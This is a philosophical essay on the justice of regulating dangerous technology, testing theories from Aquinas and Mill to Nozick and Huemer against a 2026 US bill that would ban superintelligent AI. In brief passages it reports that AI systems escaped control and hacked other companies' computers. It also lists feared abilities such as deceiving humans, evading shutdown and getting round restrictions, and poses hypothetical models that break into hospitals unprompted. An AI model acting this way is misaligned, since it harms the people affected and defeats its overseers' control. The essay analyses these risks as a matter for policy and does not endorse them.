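# When Government Regulation of Dangerous Technology Is Just: Content, Authority and Administration, with Advanced AI as the Test Case

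## Three questions to ask of any regulation

Governments forbid private stocks of nerve agent, require a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and keep a new medicine off the market until a regulator has reviewed the trials. Each of these controls on dangerous technology is a restraint, meaning a state-enforced rule that stops, delays or sets conditions on an activity. Someone who ignores it can lose money, a business or their freedom. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about what could make such force just, mostly without any particular technology in mind. Legislators are now drafting restraints on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the same arguments apply to these too.

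Regulation is hard to justify because the people it penalizes may have harmed no one. A chemist who runs an unlicensed laboratory can go to prison even if nothing has leaked, nobody has fallen ill and, for all anyone knows, nothing would ever have gone wrong. Unlike a burglar, who is imprisoned for a harm already done, the chemist suffers a definite loss because of a harm that is only possible.

Such a chemist could complain in three ways. "This rule does no good" is about content, meaning what the rule requires or forbids and for what purpose. "You had no right to make it" is about authority, the right to make rules that others have a duty to follow. "You gave my rival a licence on the same facts" is about administration, which covers how officials publish, interpret, apply and enforce a rule. We can therefore ask three questions of any restraint: Is its content right? Did its maker have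 the authority to make it? Do officials administer it fairly? A good answer to one complaint does not answer the other two, and theories of just regulation disagree largely over which complaint matters most.

### Justice, legitimacy, authority and the duty to obey

Everyday political talk conflates justice, legitimacy, authority and the duty to obey. The justice of a rule depends on how people fare and stand towards one another under it. Legitimacy is the moral standing of an institution or a decision to use coercive power. Authority also includes a claim on the people subject to it, and the duty to obey is that same claim seen from their side. A taxpayer can think a tax is unjust and the parliament that passed it is legitimate, and still wonder whether they have a duty to pay as well as a wish to avoid court.

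The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it have faith in it because it is old, because its leader inspires them or because they trust its legality. This is perceived legitimacy, and a survey can measure it. Weber thought an order that people believe in is more stable than one that rests on self-interest or habit. A poll showing wide support for a ban on some kind of AI would therefore be evidence that the ban could last, but not that it was morally justified, since people have put their faith in rulers with no moral claim to it. The political theorist David Beetham took a position in between, on which power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe in it.

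A second distinction, which matters more in arguments about regulation, is between whether a state may use force and whether anyone must obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* separates three grades of legitimate political authority. The weakest is only morally justified coercion. An army that occupies territory after a just war may be justified in coercing the inhabitants, but they may have no duty to comply and may even be justified in trying to escape. At the second grade, subjects do have duties, though perhaps only a duty not to interfere. This can be nearly the same as a duty to obey, since a baseball player who ignores the umpire's directives is interfering with the umpire's job. At the highest grade, the ruler has a right to rule and subjects owe the ruler obedience, while foreign states normally owe the ruler only non-interference.

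Suppose officials lock the doors of a data centre to stop a training run that they think is dangerous. Their defenders could claim that the officials did no wrong, or make the much stronger claim that the engineers already had a duty to stop when the officials told them to. Evidence of great danger could establish the first claim, but the second requires some fact about the officials, since a neighbour with the same evidence might have been equally right to lock the doors.

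Philosophers call a duty of this second sort content-independent because it arises from who issued the rule, not from what the rule says. Homework is the everyday example associated with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. A teacher who sets the exercises on page 40 expects pupils to treat the instruction itself as a reason to do them. A pupil who is sure that page 41 would teach more still has to do page 40. The duty not to hit a classmate is different, because it exists whether or not the teacher mentions it. A teacher's power to create duties is also limited, and could not create a duty to rob a shop.

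Philosophers disagree about how strong these duties are. Raz holds that a legitimate directive is pre-emptive, meaning that it replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, much as a promise to help a friend move house takes the attractions of the beach out of consideration. Critics reply that the displaced reasons must sometimes be strong enough together to outweigh the directive, and some hold that a directive is only one very heavy reason among others. For a technology developer, it matters in practice whether the duty to respect a ban depends on the ban's content. A company may be convinced, on decent evidence, that its product is safe. Whether it must comply then depends on whether it is right, unless the duty is content-independent, in which case being right about safety does not release it.

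Philip Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that the duty to obey a law comes from the law's fairness and its use in coordinating people, not from the state's legitimacy. One of his arguments is that resident foreigners are bound by the law just as citizens are, although they are formally free to leave and the state does not hold the same monopoly of power over them. In his account, citizens owe it to a legitimate state to keep their opposition within the system. They can vote, sue, demonstrate, or break the law openly and accept the conviction, but they should not try to bring the regime down. On this view, an AI company that thought a ban unjust would have plenty of room to resist it.

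Pettit also disagrees with John Rawls about how justice and legitimacy fit together. For Rawls, both draw on the same political values, but legitimacy is less demanding, so a just institution is always legitimate, while a legitimate one may be unjust. For Pettit, justice concerns the relations that a state sets up among its citizens, and legitimacy concerns the state's relation to each of them, so a state could be just without being legitimate. His example is a benevolent despot who gives the country a fair and efficient system of law. Thinkers in Pettit's republican tradition find it absurd to call that regime legitimate, because everything the subjects enjoy depends on the ruler's continuing goodwill. For the same reason, they hold that the slave of a kind master is still a slave.

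The two agree that a legitimate body can make an unjust rule. They disagree about whether being sufficiently just can make an institution legitimate. Rawls's claim that it can applies to institutions, not individual rules. A junta that issues one sensible safety rule does not become a just institution by doing so, and Rawls is not committed to calling the rule legitimate.

### Four cases

Take a country where laboratories study lethal viruses, and vary two things: what the rule says and who made it.

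| | An elected legislature, acting within the constitution | A general who seized power last month |
|---|---|---|
| Good rule | Laboratories need a licence, which they get by meeting published safety standards | A decree repeats the licensing law word for word |
| Bad rule | A law forbids a safe new way of making vaccines, to shield an established manufacturer from competition | A decree forbids the same method, to shield a factory that belongs to the general's brother |

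The licensing rule makes the laboratories equally safe in both columns, and only its maker differs. In the left-hand column, the maker stays the same while the content goes from good to bad. So a rule can be good even if its maker was not entitled to make it, and an entitled maker can make a bad rule. Most people will find the legislature's licence and the general's favour to his brother easy to judge. Theories disagree about the general's good decree and the legislature's bad law, so we can judge those cases only after explaining the theories.

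The column headings assume that the legislature is entitled to rule and the general is not, which Thomas Hobbes would have rejected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority, he held that any body able to keep public order deserves obedience, so the general would qualify once he could keep order. Raz's theory raises a different problem. He holds that authority is justified when following it helps people act better on the reasons they already have. A long record of bad rules would then count against a body's authority, so content and authority are easier to separate when judging a single rule than when judging a body's whole record.

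The grid also holds administration fixed. An inspector who takes bribes for licences would make the top left-hand case unjust without changing the law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill, raises all three questions. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most domains.

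The sponsors would dispute that AI has hurt nobody yet. Sen. Sanders's office pointed out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their systems escaping control and hacking into other companies' computers. But the ban would apply equally to developers whose systems had never escaped, so its justification has to come mainly from what future systems might do.

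The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. The September summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the later version adds its destruction. Dropping "match" matters because the first wording might have counted a product already on sale as superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify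 as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that equals human reasoning.

The bill also covers less capable systems than its title suggests. It bans any system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in the magazine Reason in November, gives the first of the six characteristics as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another as the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more, which are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors'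 announcement listed among the dangerous abilities they meant to ban. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, even for use inside the company that built it.

This clause determines what the bill would do in practice more than the definition of superintelligence does. The sponsors themselves said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories make today, though its wording is loose and how much it covers would depend on who interprets it.

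The proposal adds a temporary pause on advanced AI to the permanent bans. Stan reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic, the standard measure of how much computing went into a model). It would begin immediately, with no set end date, and lift once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly a president and the Senate filled the posts, and an administration that neglected the department would prolong the pause, even unintentionally.

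After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get the department's final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department on the science. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar stressed that the bill would leave other AI alone.

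Individual violators would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what their summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Criminal liability would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The foreign policy clause would commit the United States to preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. Casar told reporters that some people inside and outside the technology industry have objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

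All three questions apply here. On content, the main issue is whether a capability can justify a ban before it has caused any harm. On authority, Congress has a familiar claim to regulate developers in California, but a much less obvious claim to decide what developers may build in other countries, whose people don't elect it. On administration, an official would have to decide when a system "greatly" accelerates research, and someone could go to prison based on that decision.

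The bill is not law and is unlikely to become law in its present form. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for something more measured. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, which he thought might win Republican votes. It would address only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, so parts of its text may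 well return.

### The main kinds of AI control

Most AI controls in force or under discussion are milder than this one. The lightest is disclosure. California and New York both enacted laws in 2025 that require developers of the most advanced models to publish or report safety information but leave them free to build. Liability also leaves developers free to build, but makes them answer for damage. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would give AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Review before release is stricter, because the product has to wait. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced systems unless they had complied with its demands. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according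 to the text at Congress.wiki. The bill's threshold is 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket's summary, which is ten times the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause. A licence, such as the federal charter in the Sanders and Casar bill, applies to the developer as well as the product, and a company without one may not build at all. Under a ban, developers cannot even apply for permission. A treaty would bind states, each of which would then have to restrain its own developers by one of these other means, and an international agreement to ban superintelligence is still only a proposal. Voluntary guidelines, like those the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write, according to Common Dreams, are not restraints in this sense, since nobody faces force for ignoring them.

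## The view that a just rule is one that prevents wrongful harm

Disclosure laws, licences and bans restrict developers' freedom to very different degrees. Some philosophers would choose among them by their effects on people's lives. For them, the most important fact about the laboratory licence is that it protects people equally well whether a legislature or a general issues it. On this view, authority and administration matter mostly because they help or hinder good rules.

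Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian, did not go that far. His *Summa Theologiae* (in New Advent's English version, *Question 96. The power of human law*) sets three tests for a just law. It must aim at the common good, its author must act within his power, and its form must be fair, meaning that it shares out burdens in due proportion. A law that fails any of these tests is unjust, so a ruler could act within his powers and for the common good and still make an unjust law by placing too much of the burden on a few people. Form in this sense concerns the content of the law rather than its administration. A licensing law that exempted one favoured AI company would therefore fail on form however honestly officials applied it.

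Aquinas called unjust laws "acts of violence rather than laws". He thought people have no moral duty to obey them, except perhaps where disobedience would cause scandal or disorder. Martin Luther King Jr. later drew on Aquinas to defend breaking segregation laws.

Aquinas did not rank his tests, but he gave later writers grounds for putting the end first. He held that a law gets its force from serving the common good. Suppose a besieged city has a law that the gates must stay shut, and the enemy is chasing some of the city's defenders towards the walls. Aquinas would have the guards open the gates, against the letter of the law, because the lawmaker meant to save the city. He allowed this only in sudden danger. If there is time, the people in authority must decide. He also made the lawmaker's power depend partly on the end, since he thought no ruler's power extends to inflicting unjust harm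 on subjects.

John Stuart Mill had a more political reason not to judge a law only by who made it. By the time he published *On Liberty* (1859), experience with elected governments had disappointed those who hoped that a self-governing people would need no protection from its own government. In practice the majority governs, and it may want to oppress everyone else. Because even a legitimate government could make unjust laws, Mill looked for a limit on what any government could forbid.

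### Mill and the sale of poisons

Mill's harm principle holds that society may use power over an adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Other people may warn, argue and plead, but they may not compel, whether by law or by the pressure of public opinion. Mill excluded children and societies he called backward, though few of his admirers would now defend the second exclusion. He based the principle on utility, understood broadly as the permanent interests of human beings who can improve, and not on an abstract right to liberty.

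Suppose one AI lab sells a model that designs experimental drug regimens for adults who want to try them on themselves, and it tells them the risks. Another lab sells a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks. Companies use it to test their own defences, but criminals could use it to shut down a hospital, whose patients never agreed to that risk.

Mill worked through a similar problem, the sale of poisons, in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*. He accepted that a government may act to prevent crime, but he thought this power "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty" than the power to punish, because almost anything people are free to do makes some crime easier. He argued that the state would be right to ban poison if its only use were murder, but that people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, which a ban would prevent too.

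So Mill looked for rules that would hamper poisoners and hardly anyone else. The state may insist on a warning label, because any buyer would want to know that the stuff is poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase goes too far, since a certificate would always be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. Mill preferred a register, which would take an honest buyer only a few minutes but would leave evidence against a murderer. The seller would write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the type and quantity of poison, and the stated purpose. The law might also require a witness when the buyer had no prescription.

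A register might suit the network lab. It could record who asked the model to attack which system and why, while letting security testers carry on working. But a register deters only people whom the police can find and punish. It does little about a criminal in a country that won't extradite, copies that anyone can download, or a model that breaks into a hospital without any human telling it to. Mill favoured the register because it would make undetected crime much harder with little inconvenience to honest buyers. Where a register would not work, his argument is compatible with stricter rules, though he did not settle how much honest use a state may prevent.

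The drug-regimen lab is more like Mill's example of a person crossing a bridge. If the bridge is unsafe and there is no time for a warning, an official may pull the person back, since they do not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official may warn but not restrain them, because only the person crossing can judge whether the trip is worth the risk. The drug lab's users are likewise taking a risk that only they can judge to be worthwhile, so the state may require a label and keep children away from the product, but it may not ban it. The hospital's patients made no such judgment about the network model, so nobody can defend that model by appealing to their choice.

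Neither lab has much of a complaint on its own behalf. Mill regarded trade as a social act, which puts a seller's conduct within society's jurisdiction. He defended free trade on the economic ground that it usually gives better results, not on the ground of individual liberty. If a ban on a product wrongs anyone, it wrongs the people who wanted to buy it.

Mill's warning about prevention applies to the precursor clause in the Sanders and Casar bill. Almost any advance in computing "could lead to" superintelligence, and even the ability to speed up AI research, which the bill lists, has many harmless uses.

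### Feinberg on which harms count

Mill did not define "harm" precisely. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to do so in *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984). As he summarized it in *Harm to Self* (1986), harm in the relevant sense is a setback to someone's interests that also violates their rights. A boxer who loses a tooth in a fair fight suffers a setback but not a harm in this sense, because he consented to the risk and nobody wronged him. If I break a promise to drive you to the airport and you therefore miss a plane that crashes, I have wronged you, but this isn't harm either, because I haven't set back your interests.

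Feinberg also relaxed Mill's claim that preventing harm to others is the only acceptable purpose of compulsion. He held that preventing harm is always a good reason for a criminal law, but that other considerations can outweigh it, and that preventing serious offence is a good reason too.

Whether the state may punish the drug-regimen lab depends on whether the lab's users consented to the risk. The philosopher Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, for Feinberg, a risk someone accepts voluntarily is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition, but substantially involuntary harm to oneself is. If the lab hid a bad trial result, its users did not consent to the danger they faced, and the state could punish the lab for a sale that the state would otherwise have to allow.

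In the network lab's case, shutting down a hospital counts as a harm under the definition, but that doesn't settle whether the mere chance of a shutdown justifies a ban. Feinberg therefore added what he called "mediating maxims", which guide legislators when harms are uncertain or when preventing one harm causes another. In *Harm to Others* he weighed the size and likelihood of the possible harm against the value of the conduct to the person engaging in it and to others. The state may therefore step in at a lower probability when the harm would be graver, while more useful conduct justifies taking more risk.

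Suppose the network model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a shutdown that kills 2,000 people, an average of two deaths a year. If its honest users prevent attacks that would have killed ten people a year, a ban would lead to more deaths than it prevented. A safeguard that halved the risk without reducing honest use would save more lives than either a ban or no rule. Nobody has numbers this good for real models, and deciding how small a chance of catastrophe can justify restraint is a separate, hard problem.

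### Arneson's instrumentalism

Mill and Feinberg set limits on what a government may forbid, while instrumentalists about political power judge the government itself by its results. Arneson defends this position in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004). He argues that nobody, whether a king or a majority, has a right to rule as such. Unlike freedom of worship, which is mainly control over one's own life, a vote is a small share of power over other people's lives, so it must be justified by what it does for the people subject to it. The best political arrangement is the one with the best long-run results, including how well it protects people's rights and how well off they are. Arneson thinks democracy is usually the best arrangement by this standard in modern conditions.

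An instrumentalist can still object to the general who copied out a good licensing law, because generals who can decree laboratory safety can also decree anything else, and their country's record over twenty years will probably be bad. But if that record were reliably better than a democracy's, the instrumentalist would have to side with the general, and many people regard that as a reason to reject instrumentalism.

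For the network lab, the instrumentalist would look for the combination of rule and regulator that does the most good overall, counting what honest users lose. Arneson disagrees with Mill and Feinberg about the drug-regimen lab. He rejects Feinberg's absolute bar on protecting competent adults from themselves, so in his view a ban could be just if it spared users enough harm and took away little that they had reason to value. Instrumentalism alone does not require this conclusion, since Mill also appealed to results but thought that people do better in the long run when they make their own mistakes.

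### Harmless wrongs and permissible harms

Mill wrote that each individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher, argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) that anyone who takes this seriously has to give up the harm principle. He replaces it with a "sovereignty principle", under which the state may use force only to protect each person's independence from other people's choices.

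In Ripstein's best-known example, a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, takes a nap in your bed and leaves. You never find out, and the nap has no discernible effects. He has not harmed you, but he has wronged you, and almost any liberal would let the state forbid what he did. An AI system that enters a stranger's computer, looks around and changes nothing would be a modern version of this case.

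Ripstein's principle also allows some harms. A shop that opens next to yours may ruin you, but it does not use or damage anything that belongs to you. Mill agreed that the law should leave honest competitors alone, but his reason was that people in general do better when they can pursue their aims without regard to disappointed rivals. The difference could matter if AI put most translators or programmers out of work. Mill's permission depends on the general interest, so it would lapse if the losses outweighed the gains. Ripstein's principle would still allow the losses, however large, as long as they wronged nobody.

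Feinberg counted even an unnoticed trespass as a setback to the owner's interests, so he could reply that the napper did harm you. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects that the harm principle becomes empty if we stretch "harm" to cover every wrong we want to forbid.

James Edwards gives a better reply in *Harm Principles*. Ripstein assumes that the harm principle lets the state forbid an act only if the act itself is harmful. The principle could instead require that the prohibition prevent harm. If only harmful trespass were illegal, more people would enter houses that they believed were empty, and some would be mistaken. Householders would spend more on locks or feel less at ease at home. A law against all trespass prevents these harms, so it can satisfy the harm principle even though it also covers the nap. The same reasoning supports a law against all unauthorised entry into computers,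 since a developer can rarely be sure that its system will leave everything as it was. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* examines whether Mill himself would have allowed interference with harmless conduct on these grounds.

Ripstein thinks this kind of reply gives the wrong reason for punishing the napper. The napper's offence was against you, and it seems perverse to punish him because of what other trespassers might do. Edwards answers that the harm principle need not explain what makes an act wrong. Its supporters can hold that the state may punish only wrongful acts, and then only if punishing them also prevents harm. One argument for the extra condition is that only preventing harm can make up for the damage criminal law does. Punishment damages careers and families, courts convict some people who do not deserve it, and the threat of prosecution deters others from lawful activities close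 to the forbidden one. I find Edwards's reply convincing as a defence of the harm principle, but it narrows the principle's role. Preventing harm becomes one condition of a just prohibition, and something else has to explain why the napper's act was wrong.

The version Edwards defends also depends on a rule's effects, whereas Mill's wording is about its purpose. Suppose legislators require licences for AI models only to protect an established company that funds their campaigns, and the licences happen to keep dangerous models off the market. The law may pass on its effects even though it fails on its purpose. Anyone who cares about a rule's content because of how it affects people should give more weight to the effects, and treat the bad motive as a warning that the licences may end up protecting the company better than the public.

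A rule can pass a test of effects too easily. Edwards points out that a ban on picking daisies would prevent a few back injuries and allergic reactions. A ban on almost any AI model would likewise prevent some misuse. He therefore adds that legislators must compare a prohibition with other ways of preventing the same harm, and with doing nothing. The existence of an alternative does not rule out a prohibition, since the alternative might be morally worse, as sending part of the population to a gulag would be. A ban on the network model would have to be better than a register, liability for damage and review before release, even after counting what security testers would lose.

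### Who decides what counts as harm

People who accept the harm principle disagree about what harm is. Edwards imagines a doctor who maliciously gives a patient a drug that prolongs a fever. The patient is no worse off than a moment earlier and, if another doctor would otherwise have poisoned the patient, no worse off than they would have been. The doctor has harmed the patient only by comparison with the health the patient was entitled to. A developer who argues that a rival would have released the same dangerous model next week is comparing the outcome with what would have happened anyway, whereas the model's victims would compare it with what they were entitled to.

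Other disputes are about whose interests count. Feinberg thought that events after a person's death can harm the person who died, by defeating interests that outlast the person. Many people find this absurd, and legislators writing a law on AI imitations of the dead would have to decide whether such harm is possible. Feinberg admitted that, once all his maxims are added, the harm principle loses "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

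So someone has to decide, and Mill accepted this. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* he allowed punishment for harmful acts if society "is of opinion" that its protection requires it. Critics conclude that nobody can judge a regulation by its content alone, because reasonable people will disagree about the content. Some consider this disagreement the main argument for democracy.

A defender of the content view can reply that deciding a question does not make the answer right. If a legislature wrongly concludes that a harmless model is dangerous and imprisons its developers, those developers suffer an injustice even if the legislature followed its voting rules. On Arneson's theory, whoever would decide best should decide. That might be a legislature when the question is how much risk a country should run, and an expert agency when it is whether a particular model can break into a hospital's computer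 systems.

This is a consistent answer, but people who disagree about harm will also disagree about who is good at judging it. A regulator with a long record of sound decisions could at least point to that record. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill would have no record when it made its first decisions, so a developer who thought those decisions mistaken would have little reason to defer to it.

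## The view that the state may do only what a private person may do

A developer who sees little reason to defer to a new department might go further and ask why an official may stop anyone at all. Libertarians want a state that does little more than protect people and their property. Philosophical anarchists deny that anyone has a duty to obey the state just because it is the state. Many in both camps think an official may do to you only what any other person could rightly do.

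The idea goes back to the English philosopher John Locke, who in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690) imagined people living without a government. They may act and use their possessions as they think fit, "without asking leave", and nobody is born with power over anybody else. A moral law still forbids them to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. Because they are equals, any power to enforce that law belongs to all of them. Anyone may punish a thief, and may restrain or even destroy what is "noxious" to mankind.

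Locke expected readers to find this strange, so he asked how an English court could punish a foreigner. English statutes get their force from a legislature that has no authority over a visitor from America. Locke argued that if the court may still punish the visitor for a crime, it must be using a power that every person has over every other.

On this account, a government that shuts a dangerous laboratory uses a power that its citizens already had. But Locke was writing about people who had broken the moral law, and it isn't obvious that someone who has only created a danger has broken it.

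### Nozick on rights as limits

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), turned Locke's equality into a limit on government, arguing that people may not do through a state what they may not do to each other as individuals. He treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of breaking them. He thought only a minimal state was legitimate, one that protects life, liberty, property and contract.

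The previous section compared the deaths that a ban on a hacking model would prevent with the deaths it would cause. Nozick would not let that comparison settle the matter. A person may sensibly put up with the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because the same person gets the benefit. But when one person suffers so that another can benefit, the two do not form a larger whole that is better off, and the person who suffers has been used for the other's benefit.

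The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian can think less suffering is better, whoever is spared it, without believing in a larger social being that enjoys the total. Nozick therefore needs the further claim that losses and gains can be balanced only within a single life, and many people reject that claim when the numbers are large.

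Side constraints protect the public from developers as well as developers from the state. Under Nozick's argument, a company may not release a model that it knows will kill particular hospital patients, even if the model would also cure diseases and save far more people. The release would be wrong for the same reason that it would be wrong to sacrifice the company's owners to the public good. Real models create a risk of death rather than a certainty. Nozick discussed risk separately, in a chapter on prohibition and compensation that bears on how much risk justifies restraint.

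### Wolff and Simmons on the duty to obey

Nozick asked what a state may do to people, while the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff asked whether people must obey it. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, Wolff (1970) argues that every adult has a duty of autonomy, which means working out for themselves what they ought to do. They may take advice, but only after judging that it is good.

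Wolff imagines a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would lead to deaths. He would follow a fellow passenger's orders for the same reason if everyone else went along with them, so he isn't really obeying the captain. Similarly, an engineer whom a regulator tells to halt a training run should halt if the run is dangerous, just as she should have if a colleague had warned her. If the regulator is wrong about the danger, she may still have reason to comply, for instance to avoid undermining a useful system of inspection, but the regulator's official status gives her no further reason.

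Wolff admits that people sensibly leave decisions about their health to a doctor, and wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to defer to experts. Raz's theory of authority builds on cases like this. An engineer whose company is racing its rivals may be a poorer judge of danger than an inspector. If so, she does better by deferring, and it is hard to see why she would have a duty to insist on her own judgment. Wolff's argument also leaves open whether officials may use force, for example to lock the data centre.

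*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a duty of autonomy. It distinguishes showing that a state does good and is better than having no state from showing that it has a right to rule a particular person. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and sell excellent policies, but it still can't enrol you without asking and send you the bill. States can do much that insurers cannot, such as suppressing violence, but Simmons's Lockean thinks that usefulness gives neither of them a right over unwilling people. Such a right has to come from dealings between the state and the person, and for Locke that meant free consent.

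A state could therefore have a right to rule a naturalised citizen who swore allegiance but not her neighbour, who was born there and never agreed to its rule. Simmons applies the same point to Nozick's minimal state. If an army imposed a minimal state on a population, that state would have no more right to enforce justice than any group of its subjects.

Simmons still holds that everyone has a duty not to harm others, with or without a state. Suppose the Department of Artificial Intelligence proposed by Sanders and Casar did its job superbly. A developer who had never consented to its rule would have a duty to hospital patients not to release a model that could shut their hospital down, but she would have no duty to apply to the department for a license. The department could stop her dangerous model, but it would struggle to justify fining her for an unlicensed model that was safe.

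### Huemer's test

Michael Huemer, an American philosopher, turned this way of thinking into a method in his book *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). The European Liberal Forum's *Does the state have the right to coerce* (2022) summarizes its opening story. A villager starts locking up looters, then demands that the other villagers pay him for this and locks up those who refuse. He is acting like a simple government, yet most people would call him an extortionist.

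The method is to describe what the state does in plain words, without terms such as "tax" or "custody", and then to imagine a private person doing the same thing for the same reason. If that person would be acting wrongly, so is the state, unless someone can point to a fact about the state that explains why it may do what the person may not.

In an essay introducing the book, Huemer (2013) argues that the usual justifications for the state's authority fail. One is that people who live in a country thereby agree to be governed. Huemer compares this to a protection racket whose boss says that his victims agreed to pay by living in their own houses. He also argues that elections don't justify the state's authority, because if five of your friends vote to rob you and three vote against, the five still have no right to rob you.

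The best candidate is that we need a state to prevent chaos, and Huemer partly accepts it. Huemer (2025), in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, describes a lifeboat that is taking on water while too few passengers are willing to bail. A passenger with a gun may force the others to bail if nothing else will work, but he may not then tell them what to eat or redistribute their money. He may use only the least force that will keep the boat afloat, and he has no authority over the rest, since any passenger could have done the same.

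Huemer doesn't treat rights as absolute. He criticizes Nozick and others for theories that, as he reads them, forbid stealing a loaf to save someone who is starving. He relies on a presumption against coercion that gives way in a narrow range of cases, including self-defence and the defence of innocent third parties. When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the essay, a reader objected that if I may threaten passengers to save the boat, it is unclear why I may not threaten a doctor to get an operation I can't afford. Huemer needs to explain why only one of these counts as an emergency, and his answer will determine how much regulation his theory allows.

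### From dynamite to AI models

Suppose your neighbour keeps a tonne of old, unstable dynamite in a shed beside a nursery school. He refuses to move it, and the police are too far away to help. Most people would let you break the lock and take the dynamite away, because you would be defending children who never accepted the danger. You could not take his car or burn down his house to punish him. If the shed stood miles from anyone else, you would have no right to touch the dynamite.

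If you announced that nobody in town may store anything flammable without your annual permit, and locked up a man who kept a can of paint thinner without one, hardly anyone would accept that, even if you ran the permits honestly. The right to remove the dynamite does support some milder measures, though. If you could have taken it away, you may instead offer to let your neighbour keep it, on condition that he moves it to a proper bunker and lets you check it every month.

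A company that poorly secures a model able to hack into hospitals without human direction is like the man with the dynamite. If a private person could rightly stop the release, so could the state. Whether private people may use force against AI companies is a separate question, because a government exists that could act instead. Requiring a licence for every large training run is harder to defend, because it also stops developers whose models are harmless.

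The one good argument for such a licence is that nobody can tell by looking which models are dangerous. If a warehouse on your street held a hundred sealed crates, and there were good evidence that one of them contained a bomb, opening them all would interfere with ninety-nine innocent owners. Most people would probably still allow it if each crate took ten minutes and the bomb could kill everyone on the street. They would be less willing if the inspection took a year, or if the evidence were only that crates sometimes contain bombs. Huemer's test gives similar results for four kinds of AI control.

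| What the state does | The same act by a private person | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a model that tests show can shut down hospitals | You stop a neighbour from leaving unstable dynamite by a school | Allowed, with the least force that works |
| Tests the largest models before release | You open every crate because one of them probably holds a bomb | Allowed if the evidence is good and the delay short |
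| Pauses all large training runs until a new department has its staff | You close the warehouse until you have hired enough inspectors | Hard to justify unless the danger is great and nothing milder would work |
| Fines a firm for paying its workers a low wage to label data | You take money from an employer because you dislike a wage that both sides accepted | Forbidden |

The last row shows that the test rules out much ordinary regulation. Huemer's list of things governments have no business controlling includes the drugs people take, the wages they pay, the wheat they grow on their own farms and whether they buy health insurance. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the test.

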